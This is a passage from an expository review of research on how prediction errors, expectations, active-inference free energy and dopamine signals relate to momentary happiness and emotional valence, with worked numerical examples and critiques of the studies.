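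In the test group, the difference between the actual and predicted grades strongly predicted positive feelings (coefficient 3.10, standard error 0.43). The grade itself had no detectable additional effect (0.21, standard error 0.21). Negative feelings also depended mostly on this prediction error (−2.69), although the grade had a smaller effect (−0.69).

If both predictors are in the same units, the two coefficients for positive feelings are equivalent to an effect of 3.31 for the grade and −3.10 for the prediction. A higher expectation would then have lowered positive feelings nearly as much as a higher grade raised them, which is close to what a pure prediction-error theory implies. Expectations had a smaller net effect in the gambling game, perhaps because the players rated their happiness soon after looking forward to the outcome, whereas the students received their grades well after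 the exam.

The feelings also lasted much longer than those in the game. A surprising grade's effect on positive feelings took at least six hours to halve, and its effect on negative feelings took at least eight. In the University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020), co-author Ross Otto calls the persistence of the negative emotions surprising.

*Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors* (Villano and Heller, 2024) used the same method with 687 chemistry students, some of whom could lose their chance to study medicine if they failed the course. Students who beat their prediction by 15 points had positive feelings 0.71 standard deviations above their usual level at first, and 0.14 above it seven and a half hours later. Falling 15 points short had a much larger effect, −1.94 standard deviations at first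 and −0.65 after the same interval.

This asymmetry matters for any measure built on prediction errors. If a student scores 15 points above her prediction on one exam and 15 points below it on the next, her errors average zero, but the second result lowers her mood much more than the first raises it. The happiness equation gives both errors the same weight, so it would not capture this difference.

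About a third of the chemistry students had at least moderate symptoms of depression at some point in the semester. Good surprises improved mood less in students with more symptoms, but Villano and Heller found no such difference in reactions to bad surprises or to the grades themselves.

The grades in both studies came from real exams, so the researchers could not assign good and bad surprises at random. Students who do worse than they expect may differ in other ways that affect their mood. Expectations also often drift downwards during the wait for a grade, so it is hard to know what students expect when they see it. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) discusses research showing that, from one exam to the next, students adjust their expectations more after good surprises than after bad ones. An observer who assumed that students learn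 equally from both would probably miscalculate the next prediction error.

### Which surprises matter, and for how long

A lucky bet can be surprising because it was unlikely to win or because it paid a lot. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the two with a game in which 75 people bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed the random number of points each car would pay if it won, but players had to learn from experience which car won more often.

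Suppose a player believes that a car wins 80% of its races. When the car wins, the error about the probability of winning is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. But the reward prediction error grows with the prize, from 10 − 8 = 2 for a prize of 10 points to 50 − 40 = 10 for a prize of 50.

Happiness followed the error about probability more closely than it followed reward prediction errors. The error about probability accounted for 50% of the variation in ratings when the better car stayed the same, compared with 38% for reward prediction errors. When the cars swapped roles every 20 races, the figures were 44% and 39%. The players took the prizes into account when choosing a car, but they didn't need to learn them, because the prizes were shown on the screen. Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness reflects what a person needs to learn. If they are right, an observer can't calculate someone's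 happiness from payoffs and odds without knowing what that person is trying to learn.

However, a much simpler model, which only counted recent wins and losses, did about as well. It accounted for 57% of the variation in the stable game and 63% in the changing one, compared with 58% and 62% for the best model with expectations, which combined the error about probability with the estimated chance of winning. Blain and Rutledge did find that the weight on errors was larger than the weight on expectations in both games, so expectations had some influence. But the equation mostly captured that people felt better after winning than after losing.

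The forgetting factor gives recent events the most weight. Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021) challenged this assumption in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*. In their primacy model, a player's expectation on each trial is the average of all payoffs received so far, instead of the expected value of the gamble on offer. Early payoffs enter every later average, so they keep affecting mood.

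By the fifth trial, for example, the player has formed four expectations, which are the averages of the first one, two, three and four payoffs. With a forgetting factor of 1, mood depends on the sum of these expectations. The first payoff contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 times its value to that sum, and the fourth contributes only a quarter of its value. The model still gives recent prediction errors more weight than older ones, so a new win also affects mood.

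Keren and colleagues compared the models by predicting each rating from the ones before it. In a random game like the original, the primacy model's median squared error was less than 4% lower (0.0165 against 0.0171). It was 14% lower in a game where the software adjusted long runs of good and bad surprises to strongly affect each player's mood, and 40% lower among depressed adolescents who played that game. The evidence for primacy is therefore weak in the game that produced the happiness equation and stronger when surprises come in long runs. The primacy model's average of all past payoffs also changes slowly, so some of its advantage may come from following gradual trends in mood, whatever their cause.

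### How much of the fit comes from events

Mood tends to decline during these games, whether people win or lose. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by adding a term that makes happiness rise or fall steadily over the session. With this term, the equation explained an average of 67% of the variation in ratings from 44 people in a laboratory, 69% and 64% in online samples of 747 and 235 people, and 47% in a sample of 116 patients with affective disorders. In all four datasets, prediction errors again had a larger weight than expected values.

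Wang and colleagues studied how depression and anxiety affect the weights. Because many people have both, the researchers used questionnaires to separate the symptoms specific to each from the distress common to both. In the three non-clinical samples, people with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to prediction errors, and people with more anxiety-specific symptoms reacted more. The correlations were small, and the link with anxiety was clear only after the researchers pooled the samples. These opposite effects could explain why some earlier gambling studies found that depressed people reacted normally to surprises.

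People also differ in other parts of the equation. In *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients*, Wang, Nan and colleagues (2026) fitted the equation to ratings from 83 adolescent inpatients. Guaranteed rewards affected mood less in patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour than in the other patients. A formula with one set of weights for everybody would therefore be systematically wrong about some of the people whose welfare is most at risk.

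A drift term contains no information about what happened to the player, so a high r² may partly reflect the passing of time. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) tested how much accounting for events improves the fit. They asked 163 healthy volunteers to rate their mood during a lottery, a general-knowledge quiz or a set of puzzles, then compared several versions of the happiness equation with a straight line over time. The best version beat the straight line for only 54% of people in the lottery, 70% in the quiz and 69% in the puzzles.

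That best version also left out expected values and used only outcomes and the effect of current mood on how good an outcome seems. In the lottery, mood correlated only weakly with recent winnings (0.08) and recent prediction errors (0.06). Both correlations were higher in the quiz and the puzzles, where success seemed to depend on the player, but mood again correlated more strongly with outcomes than with prediction errors. One possible reason for the weak results is that the volunteers made an unrelated economic choice after learning each outcome and before rating their mood.

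Most of the volunteers repeated the task two weeks later. Their sensitivity to outcomes was moderately stable, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.62 between sessions. The forgetting factor was much less stable, with correlations of about 0.2 in the quiz and the puzzles and no significant correlation in the lottery. Blain and Rutledge had found a correlation of 0.41 between the forgetting factors from their two games and suggested that the factor might be a stable trait. However, their players completed both games with only a break in between.

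The fit also depends on the task. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* (2021) found that a version of the equation that used only past rewards accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings, with a forgetting factor of 0.40. An r² from one game is thus a poor guide to how well the equation will fit ratings in another, let alone outside the laboratory.

### Errors, expectations or outcomes

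An outcome that beats expectations is usually also a good outcome, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. In *Emotion and prediction errors*, Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend testing prediction errors in the same model as the predictions and outcomes used to calculate them. They also warn that people's ratings of how they feel about an outcome may already include their surprise at it.

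Forbes and Bennett (2023) ran a test of this kind with 300 people playing a risky game online. After accounting for the size of the reward, they found that worse-than-expected outcomes had an extra effect on feelings, but they detected none from better-than-expected outcomes. The effect appeared only when players had chosen freely and did not see what the other option would have paid.

In 2025, two sets of experiments led to opposite conclusions about what drives feelings. The dispute grew out of an experiment on visual judgements, which Voodla (2026) describes in the doctoral thesis *Does it feel right?*. Thirty-nine people judged which way most of the dots in a moving cloud were going and rated how they felt. The trials came in blocks of six, each labelled as mostly easy or mostly hard. Participants felt better after easy trials and also in easy blocks. A simple prediction-error theory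 implies that they should feel worse in easy blocks, since an easy trial should be a nicer surprise when people expect a hard one. Voodla and two colleagues concluded in 2024 that feelings did not reflect prediction errors in this task.

Vrantsidis, Voodla and Sabbagh (2025), in *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence*, argued that the short blocks had mixed two kinds of error. At the start of an easy block, people may be pleasantly surprised by the block as a whole, and six trials may be too few for this to wear off. The researchers lengthened the blocks to 50 trials and removed the labels, so that people had to learn from experience what to expect. People felt best at the start of easy blocks, but this faded. After the researchers controlled for these early effects, for gradual trends and for feelings left over from the previous trial, people felt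 better in hard blocks than in easy ones on trials of the same difficulty, as the prediction-error theory implies. The paper concludes that only errors drove feelings, and that expectations and outcomes in themselves had a negligible effect.

Voodla's thesis draws the more moderate conclusion from the same experiment that feelings reflected both surprise and how well people were doing. If only prediction errors matter, raising the outcome by some amount must improve feelings exactly as much as raising the expectation by the same amount worsens them. If outcomes also matter in themselves, their effect should be larger. Deciding between these readings therefore requires comparing the sizes of the two effects, not just showing that they have opposite signs.

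The opposing evidence comes from classical conditioning, in which a cue repeatedly precedes an outcome until people learn to expect it. After fifty pairings with something pleasant, a cue still has a high value but no longer changes people's expectations. *Affective valence tracks value rather than value updates during classical conditioning* (2025) reports three studies in which feelings tracked value rather than changes in value. More optimistic expectations could also make people feel better about the actual outcome, whereas a prediction-error theory implies they should feel worse.

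Parr (2026), in *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, also draws on conditioning experiments to argue that valence reflects value, specifically how desirable something is relative to a comparison point. That point could be an expectation, or perhaps another person's pay or last year's holiday. Parr also reports that in reinforcement-learning tasks, several kinds of computation each contributed separately to how people felt, which makes it less likely that any single quantity explains those feelings.

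Part of the disagreement probably arises because expectations affect happiness in two ways. In the happiness equation, higher expectations make people feel better before an outcome and worse when they compare the outcome with what they expected. The balance between these effects could easily differ between tasks. A cue in a conditioning experiment mainly gives people something to look forward to or dread, while a grade that arrives days after an exam mainly leads them to compare it with the grade they expected. If the balance does differ, a formula for valence needs to specify when each effect dominates, but the happiness equation only provides fixed weights for one kind of game.

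### Days, losses and serious events

The gambling studies show, across thousands of people, that small, recent wins and surprises measurably affect how happy people say they are. With the average forgetting factor in the scanner study, half of this effect disappears in about one and a half trials, or roughly half a minute. For an exam grade, that took at least six hours, hundreds of times longer. The forgetting factor must therefore depend on the event as well as the person, and none of these studies gives a rule for setting it for a promotion or a divorce.

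Serious events also change what happens afterwards. A man who loses his job gets one large negative prediction error when he hears the news. Over the next months, he may get many smaller ones from rejected applications and unexpected bills, and some relief when a friend helps him. A model of his mood would have to separate the fading of the first shock from the effects of these later events. The exam studies avoided this problem by following students for only about eight hours after a single piece of news.

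The games are also poorly suited to studying loss. In the scanner study, any losses came out of £20 the experimenters had provided. Blain and Rutledge found that losing a race affected happiness more than winning one, and the chemistry students reacted more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones. Yet when Carrillo and colleagues simulated players who reacted differently to good and bad outcomes, their standard method of comparing models consistently selected the simpler model without that difference. Ratings from such games may therefore not show how much more losses affect happiness than gains do.

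Most of the games involve only the player's own winnings, but in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026), people played with a partner. Their happiness also rose with the partner's rewards, which accounted for 5% to 6% of the variation in ratings, while their own rewards accounted for 16% to 20%. The partners were connected only through the game, so these results are little evidence of how much a person's happiness depends on how well a spouse or child is doing.

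Asking people about their feelings may also change what they learn about those feelings. In the experiments in *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025), people who had been reporting their feelings got better at predicting how they would feel. Practising the task without reporting feelings did not bring the same improvement. People who rate their happiness every minute may therefore form different expectations about their feelings than people who don't.

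For welfare, the most important number in the equation may be the baseline. Keren and colleagues found that mood ratings at the beginning of the game correlated at −0.69 with depressive symptoms among adults and −0.62 among adolescents. Wang and colleagues found a weaker correlation, −0.17, between depressive symptoms and the baseline estimated from the equation. Researchers estimate this baseline from each person's own ratings, and the rest of the equation describes how happiness moves around it. The rest of the equation doesn't explain why someone has been miserable for months, though it can help predict that they will feel a little better after a lucky bet.

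## Active inference: valence as a sign of how well predictions are going

In the gambling studies, a surprise was good or bad depending on how much money it brought. Active inference is a theory about surprises of every kind, including an unfamiliar noise or a missing stair. It holds that perception and action both serve to make a person's sensations match the brain's predictions. Several researchers have proposed that people feel good when this is going well and bad when it is going badly. They define "going well" differently, and their formulas can assign opposite valences to the same moment.

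### Free energy

A person who hears barking can infer that a dog is nearby without seeing it. In active inference, the brain makes such inferences by settling on the beliefs with the lowest free energy. Smith, Varshney and colleagues (2022), in *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework*, put the quantity into words:

free energy = complexity + prediction error

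Complexity measures how far the new beliefs depart from the old ones. Prediction error measures how poorly the new beliefs account for what the person senses. In symbols,

F = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) ) − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, p(s) is its probability before the observation o, q(s) is the probability the person gives it afterwards, and p(o | s) is how likely the observation would be in that state.

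Suppose the woman on her way to the bakery is 90% sure that it is open. Its lights are on 90% of the time when it is open and 10% of the time when it is closed. This morning the window is dark. If she stays 90% sure that the bakery is open, the complexity is zero, but the prediction error is 2.08 because an open bakery is rarely dark. If she becomes 99% sure that it is closed, the prediction error drops to 0.13 but the complexity rises to 2.22, for a total of 2.35. The total is lowest, at 1.71, if she thinks the chances are even, which gives a complexity of 0.51 and a prediction error of 1.20. The ordinary rules of probability also give even chances.

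Thinking can't reduce the total below 1.71, which is the surprise of the dark window, the negative logarithm of its 18% probability. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, write free energy as this surprise plus the distance between the person's beliefs and the correct ones. The woman can close that distance by changing her beliefs, but to reduce the surprise she has to act, perhaps by walking to a bakery with its lights on.

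### Preferences as expectations

This formula does not yet represent what anyone wants. Active inference adds wants by treating preferred outcomes as expected ones. Joffily and Coricelli give the example of a rabbit that expects to visit foxes. Such a rabbit would not live long enough to have many offspring, so the animals that survive are those that expect conditions in which they can survive. *Generalised free energy and active inference* treats reward as the log probability of an observation, so the more probable an agent considers an outcome, the more attractive that outcome is.

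That paper uses a simulated maze shaped like a T. One arm contains a reward, another is empty, which the agent dislikes, and a third contains a cue that shows where the reward is. Suppose the agent values the reward at 2, the empty arm at −2 and neutral places at 0. The usual way to turn these values into probabilities is to raise e to the power of each and divide each result by their total. The agent then "expects" to observe the reward 87% of the time, a neutral place 12% of the time and the empty arm just under 2% of the time, however often the maze provides each. These percentages represent the agent's preferences and are separate from the probabilities it uses to forecast what will happen if it turns left.

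To choose between plans, the agent compares their expected free energy, G:

G = −information gain − expected reward

Suppose the agent has two moves, must stay in either outer arm once it enters, and doesn't know which one holds the reward. If it goes straight to one, its expected reward is zero, because the good and bad possibilities cancel. It still learns which arm is which, an information gain of ln 2, so G is about −0.69. If it visits the cue first, it gains the same information and then collects the reward on its second move, so G is about −2.69. Lower is better, so the agent goes to the cue. Once it has learned that the reward is always on the left, the cue provides no new information. Going straight to the left arm then yields a reward of 2 on each move, for a G of −4, compared with −2 for visiting the cue first.

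Precision, written γ, is an agent's confidence in these calculations, and the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(−γG). If an agent has two plans and one has a G 2 units lower than the other, the agent picks that plan 88% of the time with a precision of 1, but only 62% of the time with a precision of 0.25.

### Valence as falling free energy

Joffily and Coricelli define valence as the negative rate of change of free energy, so valence is positive when free energy falls and negative when it rises. They also distinguish emotions by the second derivative of free energy, that is, by whether the fall or rise is speeding up or slowing down.

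Over separate time steps, valence is the previous free energy minus the current one. The table shows this calculation for an invented series of free energy values that starts at 8.

| Step | Free energy | Valence | What free energy is doing | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +1 | falling | positive |
| 2 | 4 | +3 | falling faster | hope |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | falling more slowly | happiness |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | turning upwards | disappointment |
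| 5 | 7 | −3 | rising faster | fear |
| 6 | 8 | −1 | rising more slowly | unhappiness |
| 7 | 7 | +1 | turning downwards | relief |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | staying level | neutral |

Free energy is 7 at four of these steps, where valence is +1, −3, +1 and 0. Valence therefore does not depend on the level of free energy, and Joffily and Coricelli accept that a neutral state can have high or low surprise. The eight valences add up to 1, the difference between the starting and final values of free energy, because the rises and falls in between cancel in the sum, as they do with bodily need.

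In their proposal, valence adjusts how quickly the agent learns. When free energy is rising, the world has probably changed, and the agent should learn quickly from new information. The agent can learn slowly when free energy is falling, because its model is working. To demonstrate this, they compared a simulated agent that uses valence to adjust its learning with one that explicitly estimates how changeable its environment is.

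The treatment of hope and fear is more doubtful. In the older theories that Joffily and Coricelli discuss, a woman waiting for a train hopes it will be on time if she wants it to be and is unsure whether it will. Their own definition mentions neither desire nor uncertainty, although in their simulations hope and fear did accompany greater uncertainty than happiness and unhappiness. If someone waits a week for a biopsy result, free energy may stay level for days because no news arrives. The formula then gives a neutral feeling, though most people would be afraid. A constant pain that the person fully expects raises a similar problem.

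Joffily and Coricelli explain mixed feelings by assuming that the brain's model has several levels, from raw sensation up to abstract matters such as social rank, each with its own free energy and valence. A marathon runner could therefore feel bad at one level while feeling good at another. To combine these valences into one welfare score, someone would have to decide how much each level counts.

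The gambling game in the previous section shows why preferences matter to this definition. Winning and losing were equally likely and so equally surprising, at 0.69 each, but players were happier after winning. Surprise relative to their forecasts can't explain the difference. To explain it with this model, we have to assume that players, at some level, "expected" to win because they preferred to win.

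### Valence as confidence in one's own plans

*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) connects valence to planning. In its model, an agent infers how it feels from the expected precision of its action model, meaning its confidence that its way of choosing actions works. The paper calls this confidence subjective fitness. An agent can estimate it in any environment, whether the goal is food, money or friendship, and updates it using a signal called affective charge.

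In simplified form, affective charge is the average expected free energy (G) of the agent's plans before new evidence minus the average afterwards, with each plan weighted by its probability. Suppose going left has a G of 1, going right has a G of 3, and precision is 1. The agent starts out 88% likely to go left, so the average is 1.24. If new evidence raises that probability to 95%, the average falls to 1.10 and the charge is +0.14. If the evidence lowers it to 50%, the average rises to 2 and the charge is −0.76.

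The charge then changes the agent's confidence. Precision is 1/β, where β represents uncertainty about what to do, and the model subtracts the charge from β. A charge of −0.76 raises β from 1 to 1.76, and precision falls from 1 to 0.57. When an agent is already confident, new evidence can produce a larger negative charge than positive one. Complete certainty that left is the correct choice would bring a charge of +0.24, while complete certainty that it is wrong would bring −1.76. This resembles the exam studies, in which bad surprises affected students more than good ones did, though those studies didn't measure students' confidence in their plans.

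Hesp and colleagues tested the model on a simulated agent in a T-maze. The reward stayed on one side long enough for the agent to learn where it was, then switched sides. At first, the agent has little reason to prefer either arm. As each trial confirms what it has learned, the charges tend to be positive, its confidence grows, and it infers that it is in a good state. After the switch, it goes to the familiar arm and doesn't find the reward. The charge is negative, so the agent infers a bad state and loses confidence in the plan that used to work. Because it keeps a running estimate of its own valence, it can start the next trial with its confidence already adjusted.

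The simulation shows that such a signal would help a learner in a changing world. Hesp and colleagues call this face validity and say the next step is to fit the model to people's behaviour and brain responses. Three years later, *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* (2024) still described the neural mechanism as unclear.

### Different formulas for the same moment

Other researchers define valence differently. In *Losing Ourselves*, affect depends on whether the agent is reducing error faster or more slowly than it expected to. *Born to act* attributes to Hesp and colleagues the view that valence is positive when error reduction speeds up and negative when it slows down, but their formula does not compute this. *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* associates positive valence with a model that currently fits its environment well, so valence depends on how good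 the fit is rather than on how it is changing.

These definitions give different results at step 3 of the series, where free energy falls from 4 to 3. For simplicity, the table treats free energy and prediction error as the same thing and assumes the agent expected a fall of 2.

| Valence depends on | Source | Result at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| how fast free energy is falling | Joffily and Coricelli | good (+1) |
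| how fast it is falling, compared with expectations | *Losing Ourselves* | bad (−1) |
| whether the fall is speeding up | *Born to act* | bad |
| how low free energy is | *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* | the best moment in the series |

The formula of Hesp and colleagues can't be applied to the table because it requires the agent's plans and their expected free energies. It can also give a different result from the other formulas in everyday situations. A man who has had fifty job applications rejected may predict the fifty-first rejection perfectly, so his free energy is low and steady, but he has no confidence that anything he does will get him a job.

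Two more proposals depart further from free energy. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (2024) equates valence with the utility an agent obtained minus the utility it expected, and arousal with how uncertain its beliefs are. This definition of valence is very close to the reward prediction error. Positive valence then means the agent's prediction was too pessimistic, as *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) observes. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) makes valence depend on errors about oneself, weighted by how much they matter to one's identity. On that view, a collapsed soufflé should upset a professional chef more than someone who rarely cooks.

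*Metacognitive Feelings* (2024) divides these theories into those about regulating the body and those about the dynamics of prediction error, and considers the two groups compatible. They may well be, since the brain can predict bodily needs. But formulas in the second group give different answers about whether step 3 feels good, so anyone computing a score has to choose between them.

### From free energy to well-being

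Smith and colleagues ask whether free energy could explain subjective well-being, including people's judgements of whether their lives have meaning, as well as momentary feelings. They find the connection between well-being and expected free energy fairly straightforward. Someone whose plans keep failing to bring preferred outcomes has a poor model of the world and is likely to feel helpless, while someone who consistently believes that their plans work should have higher well-being.

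Free energy about the present is harder to connect with well-being, because the belief that best fits a person's experience may be a miserable one. Smith and colleagues point out that believing oneself worthless could minimise prediction error in some circumstances. They also describe a person who values hard work and comes home exhausted. The exhaustion may produce high free energy at a biological level, but it also confirms the person's view of themselves as a hard worker and makes them feel better about who they are. Low free energy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to report high well-being.

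Smith and colleagues also discuss people who stop reacting to a repeated source of stress. In one model, this happens as a last resort: when no action can bring the preferred outcome closer, the brain weakens the preference. Expected free energy then falls because the expected outcomes conflict less with what the person prefers. They give remaining in an unhealthy relationship as a possible result. A welfare metric based on expected free energy would record this resignation as an improvement, and a system rewarded for the metric could raise it by persuading people to want less.

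Smith and colleagues propose estimating several features of each person's model, such as how strongly they expect others to be friendly, how fast they forget old experiences and how far ahead they plan, and then relating these features to well-being. This is a more modest approach than a universal formula. The best setting for each feature depends on the person's surroundings. Expecting friendliness helps a person make friends in a welcoming town but can lead them into danger in a hostile one. An observer would therefore need a good description of the person's environment as well as their mind.

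### Tests in people

In 2022, Smith and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested whether successfully minimising free energy is associated with high well-being. The closest evidence they cited included two studies relating anxiety or uncertainty to estimates of precision. Both used the same task, and the second retested people from the first.

In this task, participants moved a figure along a runway with nine positions. Moving towards one end made a pleasant image and sound more likely, and moving towards the other made unpleasant ones more likely, with probabilities from 10% to 90%. On many trials the unpleasant end also offered 2, 4 or 6 points, so people had to decide how much unpleasantness the points were worth. An active-inference model used each person's 60 choices to estimate their decision uncertainty and emotional conflict. Decision uncertainty is the β of the previous formula, which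 is high when precision is low and mostly reflects inconsistent choices. Emotional conflict is how strongly the person wanted to avoid the unpleasant material compared with how much they wanted the points.

The original study had 478 participants, most with depression, anxiety or substance use disorders. Smith, Kirlic and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict*, retested 325 of them a year later. Decision uncertainty correlated at 0.44 with how difficult people said the decisions were, but at only 0.16 with how anxious or uncomfortable the negative pictures made them. Emotional conflict, which represents what people disliked rather than how confident they were, correlated more strongly with that discomfort, at 0.30. Decision uncertainty at the start also did not predict changes in people's depression, anxiety, or positive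 and negative feelings over the year.

A preregistered replication weakens the case further. *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (Mehta, Hakimi et al., 2025) used the same task with 480 new participants, 287 of whom came back after a year. At that second visit, decision uncertainty again correlated with reported difficulty (0.42), but its correlation with anxiety or discomfort was 0.06, which was not significantly different from zero. The correlation for emotional conflict persisted, at 0.34.

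The earlier finding that patients had higher decision uncertainty than healthy people didn't replicate either. When Mehta and colleagues combined both samples, patients with most diagnoses, including depression, did show higher uncertainty than healthy people. Patients with generalised anxiety disorder or social anxiety disorder did not, although one might expect low confidence to be clearest in these conditions. The study had little power to detect effects as small as those it observed in these two groups, so a real difference may exist.

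These results are only an indirect test of Hesp and colleagues' theory. The runway model estimates one level of confidence for a person's whole session, while affective charge is supposed to rise and fall with each piece of evidence. A closer test would estimate the charge on every trial and compare it with ratings of how people feel then, as the gambling studies did with prediction errors. The strong correlation with difficulty mainly shows that people who chose inconsistently found the choices hard.

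Defining valence as obtained minus expected utility faces the same difficulty as defining it as reward prediction error. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (2026) found that rewards and comparisons with what the other option would have yielded affected people's feelings separately from prediction errors. In their review *Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry*, Badcock and Davey (2024) are optimistic about active inference's promise but describe progress as slow.

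### The pleasure of predictable patterns

*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* (Trapp, Guitart-Masip and Schröger, 2022) reviews perception experiments that provide better evidence for a link between prediction and pleasure. In one, people saw artificial images, some of which regularly appeared together while others appeared in random combinations. When unexpectedly asked which they preferred, people chose the images that had regularly appeared together, although all were equally familiar. In another, people searched for a target among distractors and later preferred the layouts in which the distractors had revealed the target's location.

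A third experiment helps distinguish the definitions. People watched a series of images containing hidden pairs, in which one image predicted the next. They preferred the predictive image both to random images and to the image it predicted. If only low surprise mattered, the predicted image should have been at least as popular. The preference fits better with the idea that people enjoy a reduction in uncertainty, since they learn what is coming when they see the predictive image. However, these experiments measured which images people liked, not how they felt while watching, and a slight preference between images is very different from happiness.

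Music seems a good place to look for stronger feelings. Trapp and colleagues cite an experiment that varied how predictable melodies were and found that listeners' pupils dilated particularly for predictable ones, which they interpret as a sign of greater arousal and pleasure. Pupil dilation is better evidence of arousal than of pleasure. Predictability also can't fully explain why music is pleasant, because a metronome is more predictable than any song. Joffily and Coricelli's definition could explain the difference, since a listener's free energy soon stops falling with a metronome, while a melody can create uncertainty and then resolve it. But the definition also implies that the build-up of uncertainty feels bad, and listeners often enjoy it.

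Trapp and colleagues warn against treating errors in perception like errors in predicting reward. A reward can be better or worse than expected, while a prediction about a sound or an image is only right or wrong. They suggest that several mechanisms influence mood in parallel. If so, an accurate formula for valence may need to include both the satisfaction of a correct prediction and the pleasure of an unexpected reward.

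### The dark room

The best-known objection to active inference is that if people act to make their sensations predictable, they should want to spend their lives in a dark, silent room, where almost nothing unexpected happens. The objection is especially strong against theories that equate low surprise with feeling good, because they imply that people would also feel good there.

Defenders reply that a dark room is surprising for a creature like us. Smith and colleagues explain that an organism's model must give the highest probability to observations that go with survival, such as being well hydrated. A person in a dark room soon becomes thirsty, which is improbable under that model. Similarly, the model of the agent in the maze gives the reward a probability of 87% and a neutral place 12%, so sitting in a neutral place has a surprise of 2.14 at every step, compared with 0.14 for sitting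 with the reward. Expected free energy also rewards information gain, so a person who doesn't know what is outside has a second reason to leave the room, which lasts until there is nothing left to learn.

The reply succeeds, but it relies on "surprise" having two meanings. A prisoner whose guards have given him no water for two days can predict tomorrow's thirst with near certainty, so his thirst is surprising only relative to his built-in preferences. Once we separate the two meanings, the preferences explain most of why he suffers, and they play much the same role as rewards in reinforcement learning.

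They also make the theory hard to refute. After watching a hermit stay in a dark cell and a student go to a nightclub, a modeller can assign the hermit a preference for darkness and the student a preference for noise. Both then count as minimising free energy, and a modeller could do the same for anyone, whatever they did. Homeostatic theories that allow any goal to have a setpoint face the same difficulty.

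Researchers can still show that a particular model is wrong if they fix the preferences before testing its prediction. In the runway task, researchers estimated people's preferences and confidence from their choices alone, then compared both with what people said. The estimated preferences passed a modest test, correlating with reported discomfort in two samples, but the confidence estimates did not pass. The method works, but it requires inferring what people want from what they choose, which a formula for valence was supposed to make unnecessary. Fitting a model this way to the volunteers who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial would yield a preference for that trial, so the additional 30 seconds of discomfort would count as a success.

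## What brain studies show about pleasure, wanting and prediction

A theory of valence that infers people's preferences from their choices will count their mistaken choices as preferences too. Brain measurements could avoid this problem if some signal rose and fell with how good an experience feels. The best-known candidate is dopamine, whose release closely follows one of the formulas, but most of the evidence suggests dopamine has more to do with wanting things than with enjoying them.

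### Dopamine and the prediction error

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaque midbrains fired faster when the animal received an unexpected reward or noticed a cue that predicted one. These neurons fired more slowly when an expected reward failed to arrive, and a fully expected reward left their firing unchanged. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how closely this pattern matches the temporal-difference error. In the bakery example, neurons like these would fire faster at the first unusually good roll, fire at their usual rate at the tenth in a row, and slow down when the woman finds the bakery closed.

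Later experiments showed that the signal affects learning. A rat that already knows a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. If researchers stimulate the rat's dopamine neurons, it learns about the light anyway. Inhibiting the neurons has the same effect on learning as a disappointing outcome. Researchers have found similar signals in several species, including in the human striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine from the midbrain. In a 2016 study that Dudhabhate and Costa cite, dopamine there reflected errors about both the reward a person got and the reward another choice would have brought.

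Dudhabhate and Costa consider the basic finding that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also think the field is probably moving towards a new theory. Many dopamine neurons don't signal these errors. The signal is clearest in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, but even there it has exceptions. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in this area rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the prediction error should be zero. The theory can account for this if value climbs ever more steeply near the goal, so that each step brings a small positive error. Other researchers think the rise represents value or motivation.

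Dopamine neurons can also respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are about equally valuable. If the woman orders a cinnamon roll and gets an almond one that she likes just as much, her reward prediction error is zero, but some of her dopamine neurons may still react. Dopamine also contributes to learning that involves no reward. Some researchers therefore propose that it signals errors in many kinds of predictions, including predictions of reward. Such a signal would show that something unexpected had happened, but not whether it was good.

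A more radical alternative is that animals learn by looking back from each reward to work out what usually comes before it, rather than by predicting rewards from cues. Researchers can test this idea by giving extra rewards, which weaken a learned link between a cue and a reward. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened the link more when they came without warning than when a second cue announced them, and took this as evidence that animals predict rewards from cues. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) offers another explanation, in which animals treat the two cues as similar, so an announced reward still supports the original link.

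The dispute has practical consequences for anyone trying to calculate a person's expectations. In a retrospective model that *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) compares with data, the learning rate depends on the time t between rewards, in seconds:

α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(t/0.2)

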